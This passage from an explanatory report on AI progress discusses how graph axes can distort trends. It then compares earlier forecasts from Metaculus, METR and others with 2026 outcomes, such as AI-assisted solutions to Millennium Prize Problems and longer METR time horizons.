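The same shift affects graphs by date. If effective budgets multiply by the same factor every year, a time axis is equivalent to a logarithmic budget axis, and the inflection point falls on the day the curve crosses 50 percent. If budgets instead start at zero and grow by $100,000 a year, the middle row of the table reaches 50 percent after ten years but has its inflection point within the first three weeks. Two people could therefore agree on every result but disagree about whether the turning point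 has passed.

The vertical axis can also mislead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same difference in temperature. Progress may therefore look like a leap or a plateau depending on the measure plotted. If a model's success rate rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent in successive years, a graph of the success rate flattens, while a graph of the number of tenfold drops in the failure rate is a straight line. The share of problems solved at least counts something definite, although it gives an obscure question and a famous one equal weight.

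### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have tried to date some of these events, and the table compares several of their predictions with what happened. The first four come from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers.

| Event | When people forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Millennium Prize Problem solved | November 2025 | Median of September 2031 | September 2026 |
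| Riemann hypothesis solved | November 2025 | December 2059 | November 2026 |
| AI solves the next Millennium Prize Problem | November 2025 | 38% | AI solved Navier–Stokes |
| One or fewer AI solutions on Epoch AI's list by 1 May 2026 | Before May 2026 | 63% | One or fewer |
| Longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Median of 24 hours | About a working week by November |
| Time horizon without written reasoning | Based on data to April 2026 | Over 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |

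The Millennium forecasts were the furthest off. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) opened on Metaculus in August 2020 and had 230 forecasters by November 2025. A separate group of 61 people gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution by anyone, and only a 25 percent chance of one by October 2028. The Riemann forecast came from only 21 people and was 33 years too late.

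A stricter version of the question could remain open even though AI has helped solve two of the problems. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof would probably fail the first condition because Alpöge guided Claude to it. A judge could reasonably decide either way on the Navier–Stokes work, because OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed on findings. Both results would also have to wait for a journal to publish them.

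The median forecast on this question moved six months later, from June 2035 in November 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026. The June 2026 median came a month after OpenAI's unit distance result. Only 17 to 20 people made forecasts, so one or two of them could have shifted the median.

The forecast for Epoch AI's list was more successful, perhaps because it was for a definite count over a few months. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 forecasters gave a 29 percent chance of exactly two solutions and an 8 percent chance of more than two. The result was one or fewer. But on 5 March, Epoch AI removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution, because it decided no solution would be worth publishing. If it had kept the problem and credited AI, the count might have been two. The forecasters therefore had to predict Epoch AI's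 decisions about the list as well as the progress of AI.

Forecasts of METR's measure give a better record because they have stated ranges. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her estimate because progress might be speeding up. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low.

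If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's result in November is at the top of her range. That is a fairly good forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. The forecast of horizons without written reasoning, where a model has to answer at once, was less accurate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites a median forecast of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, and Astra may have reached it more than three years early.

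These forecasts were mostly too slow, but Bartosz Naskręcki's prediction that AI would settle 99 percent of current questions by the end of 2026 was far too fast. The slow forecasts were about single problems or rising scores, so one success was enough to prove them too slow. Naskręcki predicted the share of a whole set of questions that AI would settle, which means AI also has to solve the ones that companies would never choose to announce.
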